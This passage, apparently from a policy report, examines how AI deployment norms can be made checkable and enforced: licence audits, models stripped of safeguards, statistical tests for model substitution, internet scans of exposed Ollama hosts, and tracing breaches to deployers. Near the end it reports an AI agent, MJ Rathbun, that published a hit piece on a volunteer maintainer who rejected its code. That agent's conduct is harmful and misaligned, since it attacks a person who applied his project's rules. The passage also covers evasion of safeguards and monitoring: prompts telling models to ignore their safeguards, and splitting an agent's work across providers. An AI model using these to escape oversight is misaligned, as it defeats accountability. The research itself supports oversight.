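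Norms on internal practice, such as "tests before release", are much harder to check. A deployer that ran 10,000 tests and one that ran none may offer services that look identical. Outsiders can check the norm more easily if it says "before release, publishes its results on a named test, for the exact version that it offers". Anyone can then see when a report is missing, and a tester with access to the same version can repeat the test. A deployer might still invent results or run only the tests it expects to pass.

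Such norms can still prevent harm that output tests would find too late. For example, a company should check an agent's permissions before connecting it to customer records. If the permissions are wrong, an outsider watching the agent's behaviour may find out only after it has leaked the records. A customer could write a right to inspect the permissions into its contract, but others who might sanction the company still couldn't see them.

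Showing that someone breached a norm about intent requires evidence of what they meant to do. The May 2026 version of Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A model that writes exploits could help a criminal break into a system or help a company find its own weaknesses, so its abilities alone don't show what its maker designed it for.

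One solution is to list what counts as evidence of a breach. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the creation of non-consensual sexual images, among other things. GitHub's reviewers examine the project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. Outsiders can look at this evidence too, though two reviewers could still weigh it differently.

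Recognising a breach can depend on context. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a model for making videos of a celebrity. Its file name didn't mention pornography, but the uploader had stored it in a directory with many models that were clearly for pornographic use. A reviewer who looked only at the file could have passed a model they would probably have removed after seeing the rest of the directory.

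### Making a vague norm checkable

Two sanctioners could disagree about almost every part of the norm "Image services should take reasonable steps to prevent harmful sexual content." Making it easier to check would take five changes.

1. **Define the content.** Replace "harmful sexual content" with "an image that shows an identifiable real person nude or in a sexual act". This settles the lingerie example, since those images no longer count, although some people will think they should.

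2. **Ask for a result.** Replace "take reasonable steps to prevent" with "must not return". Outsiders can see what a service returns but not how hard its staff tried.

3. **Make consent checkable.** Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* stresses consent, but a tester can't see consent in an image. The norm can require the deployer to hold a record of agreement from the adult depicted and to produce it on request. It should make no exception for images of children.

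4. **Set a test and a threshold.** No filter is perfect, so sanctioners need to agree how many failures count as a breach. They could publish a procedure with 20 plain requests based on photos of adult volunteers who agreed to the test but gave the service no permission to make sexual images of them.

5. **Name an interpreter.** One body should decide doubtful cases, such as whether a drawing is recognisable as a real person, and publish its reasons for all the sanctioners to use.

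The threshold is the least obvious of these choices. Suppose a good filter lets through 1% of the test requests, a weak filter 10%, and a service without a filter returns half of the images requested. If the results of the 20 requests are independent, the chance that each service fails is:

| Images that count as a breach | Good filter | Weak filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
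| 2 or more | 1.7% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 32% | Over 99.9% |

A threshold of one image would catch most weak filters but also punish nearly a fifth of the services with good ones. A threshold of three would rarely punish a service with a good filter but would miss two-thirds of the weak ones. Two looks like a reasonable compromise, particularly if a service that fails gets a second test. A good filter would fail both tests only about 0.03% of the time, although weak filters would also go undetected more often.

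The finished norm might read: "A public image service must not return an image that shows an identifiable real person nude or in a sexual act, unless that person is an adult and the deployer can produce a record of their agreement. A service breaches this norm if it returns two or more such images in the published 20-request test, and does so again in a repeat test."

This version of the norm doesn't cover the hobbyist who makes such images at home, or a weights file that nobody has yet put into a service. A deployer could block the wording in the published test and still answer requests in slang or other languages. Keeping the exact requests secret would help, but sanctioners would then have to trust whoever chose them. The norm also doesn't account for effort, so a firm that fixes a faulty filter within an hour and one that never had a filter could get the same test result.

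The narrow definition excludes humiliating images that stop short of nudity. Sanctioners could add a second norm for these, but a catch-all phrase such as "or otherwise harmful" would bring back the original disagreement. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face has a clause that lets it decide case by case whether to restrict content that doesn't clearly fall into its listed categories. The clause sets out no criteria or process. This flexibility helps one host respond to a new danger, but gives other sanctioners little to coordinate on.

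### How licence restrictions fare downstream

Developers of open-weight models can set norms for how the models are used by releasing the weights under a *responsible-use licence*, which bans certain uses. These might include military applications or producing misinformation. The licence usually also requires anyone who builds on the model to pass the restrictions on. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* promotes one family of these licences, RAIL, and describes a flagging feature that lets users report models that break the site's guidelines.

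*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit of the problem, found that the restrictions often disappear as datasets and models are reused. The team collected the listed details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to April 22, 2025, then looked for the more popular models in software projects on GitHub.

The researchers started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's name. A name might appear only in a comment, so they analysed the code's structure to confirm that it ran the model. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models. A scanning program identified the licences in each project, and they sorted these into categories and checked them for conflicts with the models' licences. For example, a conflict arises if a model's licence requires developers to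 pass on its use restrictions but the project offers only a *permissive* licence, which allows almost any use.

Of 362,424 links between a model's licence and a project's licence, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted. In about 97% of those conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model with a more restrictive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with the same kind of licence, compared with 25.3% for *copyleft* licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms.

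The headline figure depends heavily on how one reads the AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues found only 3.2% of links in conflict when they used a compatibility table from the European Union, and 1.1% when they used one from earlier research. They argue that such tables miss the new restrictions in AI licences. That seems right, but most of the conflicts in their total involve AI-specific licences, and without those conflicts the figure would be about 5% of all links.

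The audit also compares only declared licences, so it cannot show whether a project with a permissive licence ever produces anything that the model's licence bans, or whether a project that copies every restriction follows them. Where licences conflict, developers may simply have treated the model like any other software. Jewitt and colleagues' tool could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, so many would be easy to resolve by changing a licence.

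Still, a restriction is a poor norm if the deployer never sees it. Someone who downloads an application with a permissive licence could reasonably think the licence allows almost any use, and a payment firm that checked the same licence would find no breach. Sanctioners could avoid this by publishing the norm in one place and applying it to every deployer, whatever the software's licence.

Jewitt and colleagues report no case of a licensor enforcing a use restriction, but their audit compared licences and didn't look for lawsuits. The co-founder who cited another program's terms when removing a model of Xi's voice was acting for the host, not for the licensor. A host can remove a file as soon as it decides the file breaks a rule, but a licensor has to find out about a downstream use and may have to go to court to stop it.

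### Models with their safeguards removed

A much larger test of Hugging Face's rule on intent came in 2026. On November 11, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that models on the site could be useful for cyberattacks. In July, more than 6,500 models there had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The number of dangerous models may differ, because some tagged models may be too weak to help an attacker and the count leaves out untagged models whose safeguards had been removed.

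In early October, Hugging Face removed a model whose uploader advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same developer stayed up under labels such as "unrestricted", according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article. One of them supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

The policy's wording may explain the different treatment. Advertising a model for attacks is evidence of its purpose, but calling a similar model "unrestricted" is not, even though an attacker could use either. If Hugging Face relies mainly on descriptions, an uploader can avoid having a model removed by describing it in milder terms.

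That doesn't explain every case, however. 何 also describes a model whose uploader said it had passed tests of its ability to write ransomware and software that records a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face's policy separately bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", which reads more like a norm on outputs. On a plain reading, that clause seems to cover the model whatever its maker intended.

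A norm about a model's outputs could avoid the argument about intent. It might require every downloadable model to refuse at least 90% of the requests on a published list that covers breaking into computers and writing malware. Researchers could download a model and test it against the list. A model that refused 7.5% would fail even if its page didn't call it "offensive" or "unrestricted". Some unmodified open-weight models might also fail, so setting the percentage means deciding how much open release to allow.

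It would also remove models with legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Transformer that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who sees clear risks in releasing these models for free, agrees that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Hugging Face needed a less restricted open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems that summer, although a less restricted model is not necessarily one whose safeguards have been removed.

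Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, and some evidence supports her concern. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that one open-weight model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. That figure doesn't show how often the model could find new vulnerabilities. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

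Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher whose work helped explain how models refuse requests, told Transformer about feeling "a bit torn". Arditi wants a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. Users could customise a model without removing every safeguard. A norm based on this idea would have to list which refusals users may remove. It might let them remove the refusal to analyse malicious code, because incident investigators need that analysis, but require the model to keep refusing to write ransomware. Testers could check each kind of refusal with a separate set of requests, but some requests would fit both sets, such as one for a working exploit to confirm that a repair succeeded.

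## Detecting breaches

Upstream providers can look for breaches in their own logs, while outsiders can test a service or scan the internet for exposed machines. Victims, users and employees can also report breaches. Each method misses some deployers entirely, so sanctioners need to estimate how many breaches go undetected.

### Provider logs

Provider logs cover every API deployer, including those whose products outsiders can't reach, such as internal company tools. Since the provider already carries the traffic, its main extra costs are automated checks and staff to investigate what they flag.

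The staff are necessary because most accounts comply. Suppose one account in 1,000 is in breach, and a check flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 that are in breach and 9,990 that comply, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The analysis includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the hacking techniques involved, so the total number of bans was higher. It also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, so the figure doesn't measure how many breaches occurred.

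The share of these accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were doing more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Any count of breaches can likewise rise because deployers behave worse or because investigators look harder.

Logs also contain less information about the software a deployer builds around a model than about individual requests. Anthropic gave its highest possible risk score to a group behind a spying campaign that it had disrupted and reported in November 2025. The group used 30 hacking techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk did. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human help.

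Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, scams and biological misuse. One case was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the report doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is.

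A deployer can avoid a provider's logs by running an open-weight model on its own machine. It can also conceal its identity by using somebody else's account. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Buying access through an unofficial reseller also conceals the deployer, because the provider sees only the reseller's account.

### Testing a service from outside

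Anyone who can use a service can test it, even if it runs an open-weight model on the deployer's own servers. The 20-request test for sexual images is an example, and a watchdog can similarly search app stores for banned products. Such tests are usually inexpensive, but outsiders can't use them on private services. A deployer can also evade them by recognising testers and giving them safer answers. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and varying their requests.

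It is harder to test whether a service runs the model it names. If it doesn't, safety tests of the named model may not apply to the one customers use.

#### Comparing answers statistically

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester collects several answers from both. The tester then counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and calculates

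average matches between two trusted answers + average matches between two service answers − 2 × average matches between one of each.

Suppose two trusted answers match in 20 places on average, as do two answers from the service, but a trusted answer and a service answer match in only 12. The result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. If both groups of answers came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To check whether 16 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 16 or more, the tester flags the service.

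In simulations averaging ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1.

An honest service can still be flagged. Many providers add a *system prompt*, a set of background instructions that changes how the model answers. *AgentProv* (2026) found that these instructions can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that a provider has substituted another model.

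Allowing for such differences makes cheating harder to detect, particularly when a service sends only some of its requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) examined this problem using model equality testing and a 2025 alternative, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the uniformity test takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy (*DiFR*, 2025). If the models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly through the rankings.

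Once TokenRhythm had adjusted both tests to tolerate honest variation, neither could detect a service that replaced 10% of its answers, even with 200 requests. TokenRhythm's own method first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the named model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

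*API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution in one setting where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. It also needs the named model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check services that claim to offer closed models.

#### Audits of resellers

Testers can compare a reseller of a closed model with the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three popular "shadow APIs", which sell access to models without documenting where they get it. They asked each endpoint selected questions and matched its answers to profiles of known models, a technique called *fingerprinting*. The answers from 11 of the endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. When two of the sellers claimed to offer GPT-5, the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

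Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on endpoints whose real models they knew. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 4.67% and 18.67% for model equality testing. At those rates, false flags alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24. But a fingerprint doesn't prove which model is running, and the three sellers don't represent the whole market.

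The endpoints also responded differently to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Under one attack, a reseller's version of GPT-5-mini scored twice as high for harmfulness as the official one, although both scores were very low. But all three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash scored lower than the official model. A safety test of the official API may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of a reseller's version.

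A later audit shows why one test may not be enough. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that those models usually get right and cheaper ones often get wrong. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not charge less. The sample wasn't random, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

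When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. They couldn't tell whether the resellers had changed anything, because they hadn't measured how often flags change when the reseller does nothing different. A payment firm that cut off every reseller flagged in the first round would have acted on evidence that sometimes disappeared within three weeks.

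Passing the test doesn't prove much either. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and the test missed the substitution 96% of the time. Some problems were easier to see. Four resellers returned *tool calls* (instructions for other software to take an action) even though the requests had forbidden them. None did so in the second round.

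#### Monitoring for changes

A deployer could pass a test and remove its safeguards the next day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such changes using few tokens. It uses prompts for which the model gives nearly equal probability to two possible first tokens. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it gives the same token every time.

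Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider's public records confirmed that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year, or $5,200 for 10,000 endpoints, which is much less than testing each service fully every month. However, they monitored inexpensive models and found suitable prompts on only 53 of the 93 endpoints they tried.

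The method detects changes rather than breaches, so a legitimate upgrade can trigger it, but a service that has been in breach since monitoring began won't. It is most useful for deciding which services to test again.

### Scanning the internet

Scanning can find some deployers that run open-weight models on their own machines. Many of them use Ollama, a free program that loads a model and accepts requests for it. A scanner contacts many internet addresses and records which ones respond as Ollama would.

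In January 2026, the security research group SentinelLABS published *Silent Brothers*, a survey it carried out with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines the scanner could reach) running Ollama in 130 countries.

Most hosts weren't online consistently, and 36% appeared only once. Hosts that appeared more than 100 times made up 13% of the total but accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Sanctioners who want to reduce the use of exposed models might therefore start with these roughly 23,000 persistent hosts. But a host that appeared only once may also have been in breach, and may be gone before anyone can investigate.

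SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the hosts, but the researchers could see only prompts included in the hosts' responses. Someone can also remove a model's safeguards by altering its weights, which makes such a prompt unnecessary. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, which might let a stranger do more than generate text.

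The survey was much better at finding machines than at finding the people responsible for them. Depending on the classification method, SentinelLABS couldn't identify the type of network for 16% or 19% of the hosts. Even knowing that a machine uses home broadband or a particular cloud company doesn't reveal who operates it. The blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that a student's project and a server handling a regulated company's customer data can look the same from outside.

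Internet scans detect only exposed machines, so they tend to catch careless deployers rather than careful ones. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to everyone. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes such exposure as potentially unintentional. An operator may therefore breach a norm on securing public endpoints without knowing it, while someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards can avoid the scan by keeping the default setting.

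Scanning doesn't require much money or a large team, since commercial search engines already index exposed machines. But the number of hosts found depends heavily on how and when the search is done. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the search engine FOFA, while Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own scans. The blog post, Elzer and colleagues, and the security group Cisco Talos all used another search engine, Shodan. Elzer and colleagues also cite a year-long study by Xu and colleagues.

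| Search | Period | Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, using FOFA | As of April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Cisco Talos, using Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, using Shodan | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 |
| Elzer and colleagues, using Shodan | 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |

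The two long studies count every host that appeared at any time during the study, so their totals are much larger than those of a one-day scan. The Shodan figures for September 2025 and April 2026 came from the same query, but the blog's author thinks the jump between them is partly due to Shodan becoming better at recognising Ollama.

Some hosts that look like exposed models are decoys, called *honeypots*, which security researchers set up to study attackers. Censys suspected that many of its 21,100 hosts were decoys because they appeared to run an implausible number of different services. Removing the most suspicious ones left about 10,600, of which only 1,500 answered a test prompt. A sanctioner who didn't check for decoys could have punished security researchers.

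### Reports from victims, users and employees

Reports can reveal breaches that technical searches miss. Someone depicted in a fake sexual image can report it even if a hobbyist made it at home. Users may notice that a service has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Employees can report internal failures that outsiders can't see, such as skipped safety tests.

Even providers with extensive logs use outside information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's detection tools and enforcement staff.

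Reports are easy to receive but can take a long time to check, and some may be mistaken or come from competitors. Reports also depend on someone noticing the breach and having a reason to speak up. People who lose money to a fake dating app may not realise that AI wrote the messages, and satisfied customers of an unfiltered service are unlikely to complain. A deployer that works alone has no employees to report it, while a larger one may discourage its staff from speaking out.

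### Estimating what everyone missed

Suppose two independent searches look for deployers in breach of the same norm. One finds 60 and the other finds 40, with 24 on both lists, so together they find 76 different violators.

The overlap provides an estimate of how many they missed. The smaller search found 24 of the 60 violators on the other list, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding all the other violators, its 40 discoveries are 40% of the total. The total is therefore about

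60 × 40 / 24 = 100,

which means that about 24 violators are still undetected. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. With numbers this small, chance matters a good deal, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 81 to 117.

The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a violator more likely to appear on the other. This is often wrong because some deployers are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 violators, and 50 are almost always online while the other 50 rarely are. Each search finds 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Each list then has 50 names, with an average of 34 on both, so the estimate is about 74. The persistent hosts in the SentinelLABS survey would cause this problem because any two scans would likely find many of the same ones.

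The error can be larger when both searches leave out the same places. Hou and colleagues looked for Ollama only on its default *port*, the numbered channel on which it normally accepts requests. Censys scans every port and found more than a quarter of Ollama instances on other ports. Two searches of the default port could produce nearly identical lists, suggesting that they had found almost every instance, and still miss all of those on other ports.

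The estimate will instead be too high if the searches cover different places, such as mainly cloud servers in one and mainly home connections in the other, because few deployers will appear on both lists. It will also be too high if a deployer appears on the lists under different addresses and nobody realises that the entries match.

If sanctioners underestimate the total number of violators, they will set penalties too low. Suppose they run both searches every month and find 76 violators. If the total is 100, they detect 76% of breaches. If another 50 violators are in places that neither search covers, they detect only 51%. With the earlier assumptions of a $20,000 monthly gain, 40% attribution and 0.5% false attribution, the necessary sanction rises from about $67,000 to $101,000.

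Random checks, which Sugaya and Wolitzky showed can help sustain cooperation, also avoid the problem of overlapping searches. Suppose a provider has a million accounts that its automated checks haven't flagged. It investigates 1,000 of them at random and finds two in breach, which suggests about 2,000 undetected violators. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 240 to 7,200. But the estimate doesn't depend on which accounts the automated checks rate as suspicious, as long as the investigators recognise breaches.

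Finding no breaches can also help show how rare they are. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses from resellers for malicious additions, such as harmful commands, and confirmed none. The requests were harmless ones about code and software setup. If the responses were independent and the screening perfect, the rate of malicious additions for such requests is probably below 0.09%. A reseller that tampered only with other kinds of request would have passed the screening.

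Nobody can draw a random sample of the people who run open-weight models at home, because no list of them exists. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model several times and another may copy it from a friend. An anonymous survey could reach some of these people, but those who have removed a model's safeguards to do something harmful have little reason to admit it.

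## Tracing a breach to a particular deployer

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude image of herself online. Before anyone can penalise the deployer responsible, someone has to work out which model made the image, which server ran the model, whose account controlled the server, and which person or company is behind the account. A victim has to trace all of this from the image, but a provider that spots a breach in its own logs can start at the account.

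| Step | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Output to model | Watermarks, file labels, fingerprints | Someone removes the mark, or thousands of deployers use the same model |
| Model to server | Network addresses, hosting records | Traffic passes through an intermediary |
| Server to account | API keys, billing records, request logs | The key is stolen, or the logs no longer exist |
| Account to person | Names, payment cards, identity checks | The details are false, or the account belongs to a reseller |

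If investigators complete each of the four steps 80% of the time, they identify a person in only 41% of cases, close to the 40% attribution rate in the earlier examples. Likewise, an investigator who is 90% sure of each step should be only about 66% sure of having identified the right person.

### From the output to the model

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to an output and can later detect, for example by making a model slightly favour certain words. A label in an image file's metadata can serve a similar purpose but is easy to remove. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models, labels its images as AI-generated. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against a group that misused the service, the group's software could remove the original metadata and insert its own. A deployer that runs an open-weight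 model on its own machine can often skip marking its outputs.

An intact watermark usually identifies the provider, not the customer. A provider could give each account its own watermark, but it would need an extremely low false-match rate. With a million accounts and a 1-in-100,000 chance that an unrelated account matches, each image would match about ten innocent accounts. To limit false matches to about 1% of searches, that chance would have to be 1 in 100 million.

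Without a watermark, investigators can look for traces that training leaves in a model's behaviour. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that can work from text alone. It checks whether the text correlates with the order in which a particular model saw its training examples. Text from an unrelated source should show no such correlation. The test has a provable limit on false positives, but the investigator needs the training order, which a developer may not have published.

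Other tests query the suspect model directly. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, on 160 pairs of related models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test correctly flagged 146 of the related pairs (91.25%) and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair, so 99.32% of the pairs it flagged were related.

If only one pair in 1,000 in a search were related, about 69% of the matches would be correct, although that estimate is based on a single false match.

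#### Which model came first

Knowing that two models are related doesn't show which one came first. This matters if two people publish similar models without safeguards and each blames the other for removing the safeguards. Li and colleagues' method addresses the question by comparing the two models' weights with those of a third related model.

A model can be treated as a point in space, with its weights as the coordinates. When different people fine-tune two models from the same parent, the models usually move away from it in unrelated directions, roughly at right angles. From either child model, however, the parent and the other child lie in similar directions. If the two changes were equally large and exactly at right angles, the angle at the child would be 45 degrees. The method therefore picks the candidate with the wider angle as the parent.

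The method chose correctly in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. But Li and colleagues took the family trees from descriptions on Hugging Face, so the answer key would be wrong wherever an uploader misdescribed a model's origin. The method also requires the weights of all three models, so it can't examine a service that keeps its weights private.

#### Limits of fingerprints

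*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a service that offers only an API is running the model it advertises. The test uses obscure factual questions that the advertised model answers consistently, even if wrongly. A cheaper substitute is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. The test caught all 155 substitutions tested, not counting swaps to a more expensive class of model, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of endpoints that served the advertised model. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions had been prepared.

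But 16 checks are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A test that wrongly flagged 17% of honest endpoints would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 16. Fang and colleagues ran another 30 honest trials with varied settings, also without a false alarm, but these covered only five models. In the field, they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. They describe the seven as statistically inconsistent with the official endpoints, a more careful claim than fraud.

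*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) limits the chance of leaving a true parent off a list of candidates. This guarantee is of little help to an accused deployer, because avoiding false accusations requires a limit on the chance of including an unrelated model. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that the suspect provider doesn't alter its service to evade the test, but a provider that expects a penalty has a strong incentive to do so.

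Investigators can also mistake missing data for evidence. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that the token counts services report are weak evidence that two models are related. Rate limits, data policies and missing usage figures prevented the comparison of half the pairs in the final test. The study recorded those pairs as uninformative or as errors, so that a blocked request wouldn't count as a sign that two models differed.

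Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only a model. If 5,000 deployers run it, the investigator still has 5,000 suspects.

### From the server to the person

A network address can lead to the company that hosts a server, but often no further. The company may not give an outsider its customer's name without a court order. SentinelLABS couldn't determine even the type of network for up to 19% of the exposed hosts it found.

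Account records are more useful, but some are kept only briefly. Microsoft requires Azure customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details, according to its complaint. It keeps prompts and outputs from the OpenAI service for up to 30 days, but stores none for customers it has allowed to switch off abuse monitoring. A victim who takes six weeks to find the right provider may be too late to get these records unless Microsoft has already saved them.

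The account holder may be innocent, because someone else may have stolen their API key. On Azure, an API key is a random string of 52 characters that a customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who copies it can make requests that appear to come from that customer. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use automated tools to search for them. Disabling a stolen key stops the misuse, but penalising its owner would wrongly blame them for the thief's requests.

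Other accounts are registered to people who don't exist. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. Requiring a name on every account would have done little to stop the group, because it specialised in inventing customers.

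### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, and nobody knew who was running it. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. It gets about 130 million downloads a month, according to his first post about the attack, which is quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

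The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers review proposed changes to the code. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that it submitted a change promising a minor speed improvement, and that Shambaugh rejected the change. The project required any new code to involve a human who understood it. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself.

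The agent then searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it from the rejected submission. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to February 11. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

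About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The attack therefore imposed a reputational penalty on Shambaugh, a volunteer who had applied his project's rules.

#### What the activity record showed

Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to collect its GitHub activity. Shambaugh published the record on his blog, The Shamblog. It showed the agent working at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this run.

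A person would have needed sleep, so the unbroken activity is good evidence that software was doing the work. It doesn't show whether the operator ordered the attack, since one short message at any point would have been enough to do so. It also doesn't show where the operator lived. Shambaugh plotted the activity by time of day, but thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were writing to the agent.

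#### The operator comes forward

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had sent the agent only brief messages, such as "respond how you want".

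The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for autonomous agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. One provider might have seen it writing code and another researching Shambaugh, and neither would necessarily have had reason to connect the two.

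Spreading the work hid the pattern, but it may also have left several companies, instead of one, with records that could identify the operator. It was hard to know which companies to ask. The AI Incident Database still lists both the deployer and the underlying model as unknown.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one well-informed victim's estimates. For some norms, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. An operator whom the victim can't reach, for example, has broken a norm that operators must be reachable.

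Neither Shambaugh's account nor The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* mentions a formal penalty. The operator apologised. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record, and that account became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt. The operator therefore suffered some bad publicity but did not have to reveal their name.

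In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the incident to argue that some conditions make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They looked for 20 such conditions in OpenClaw and found 17. In the incident, the only actor anyone could identify was the agent, which nobody can sue.

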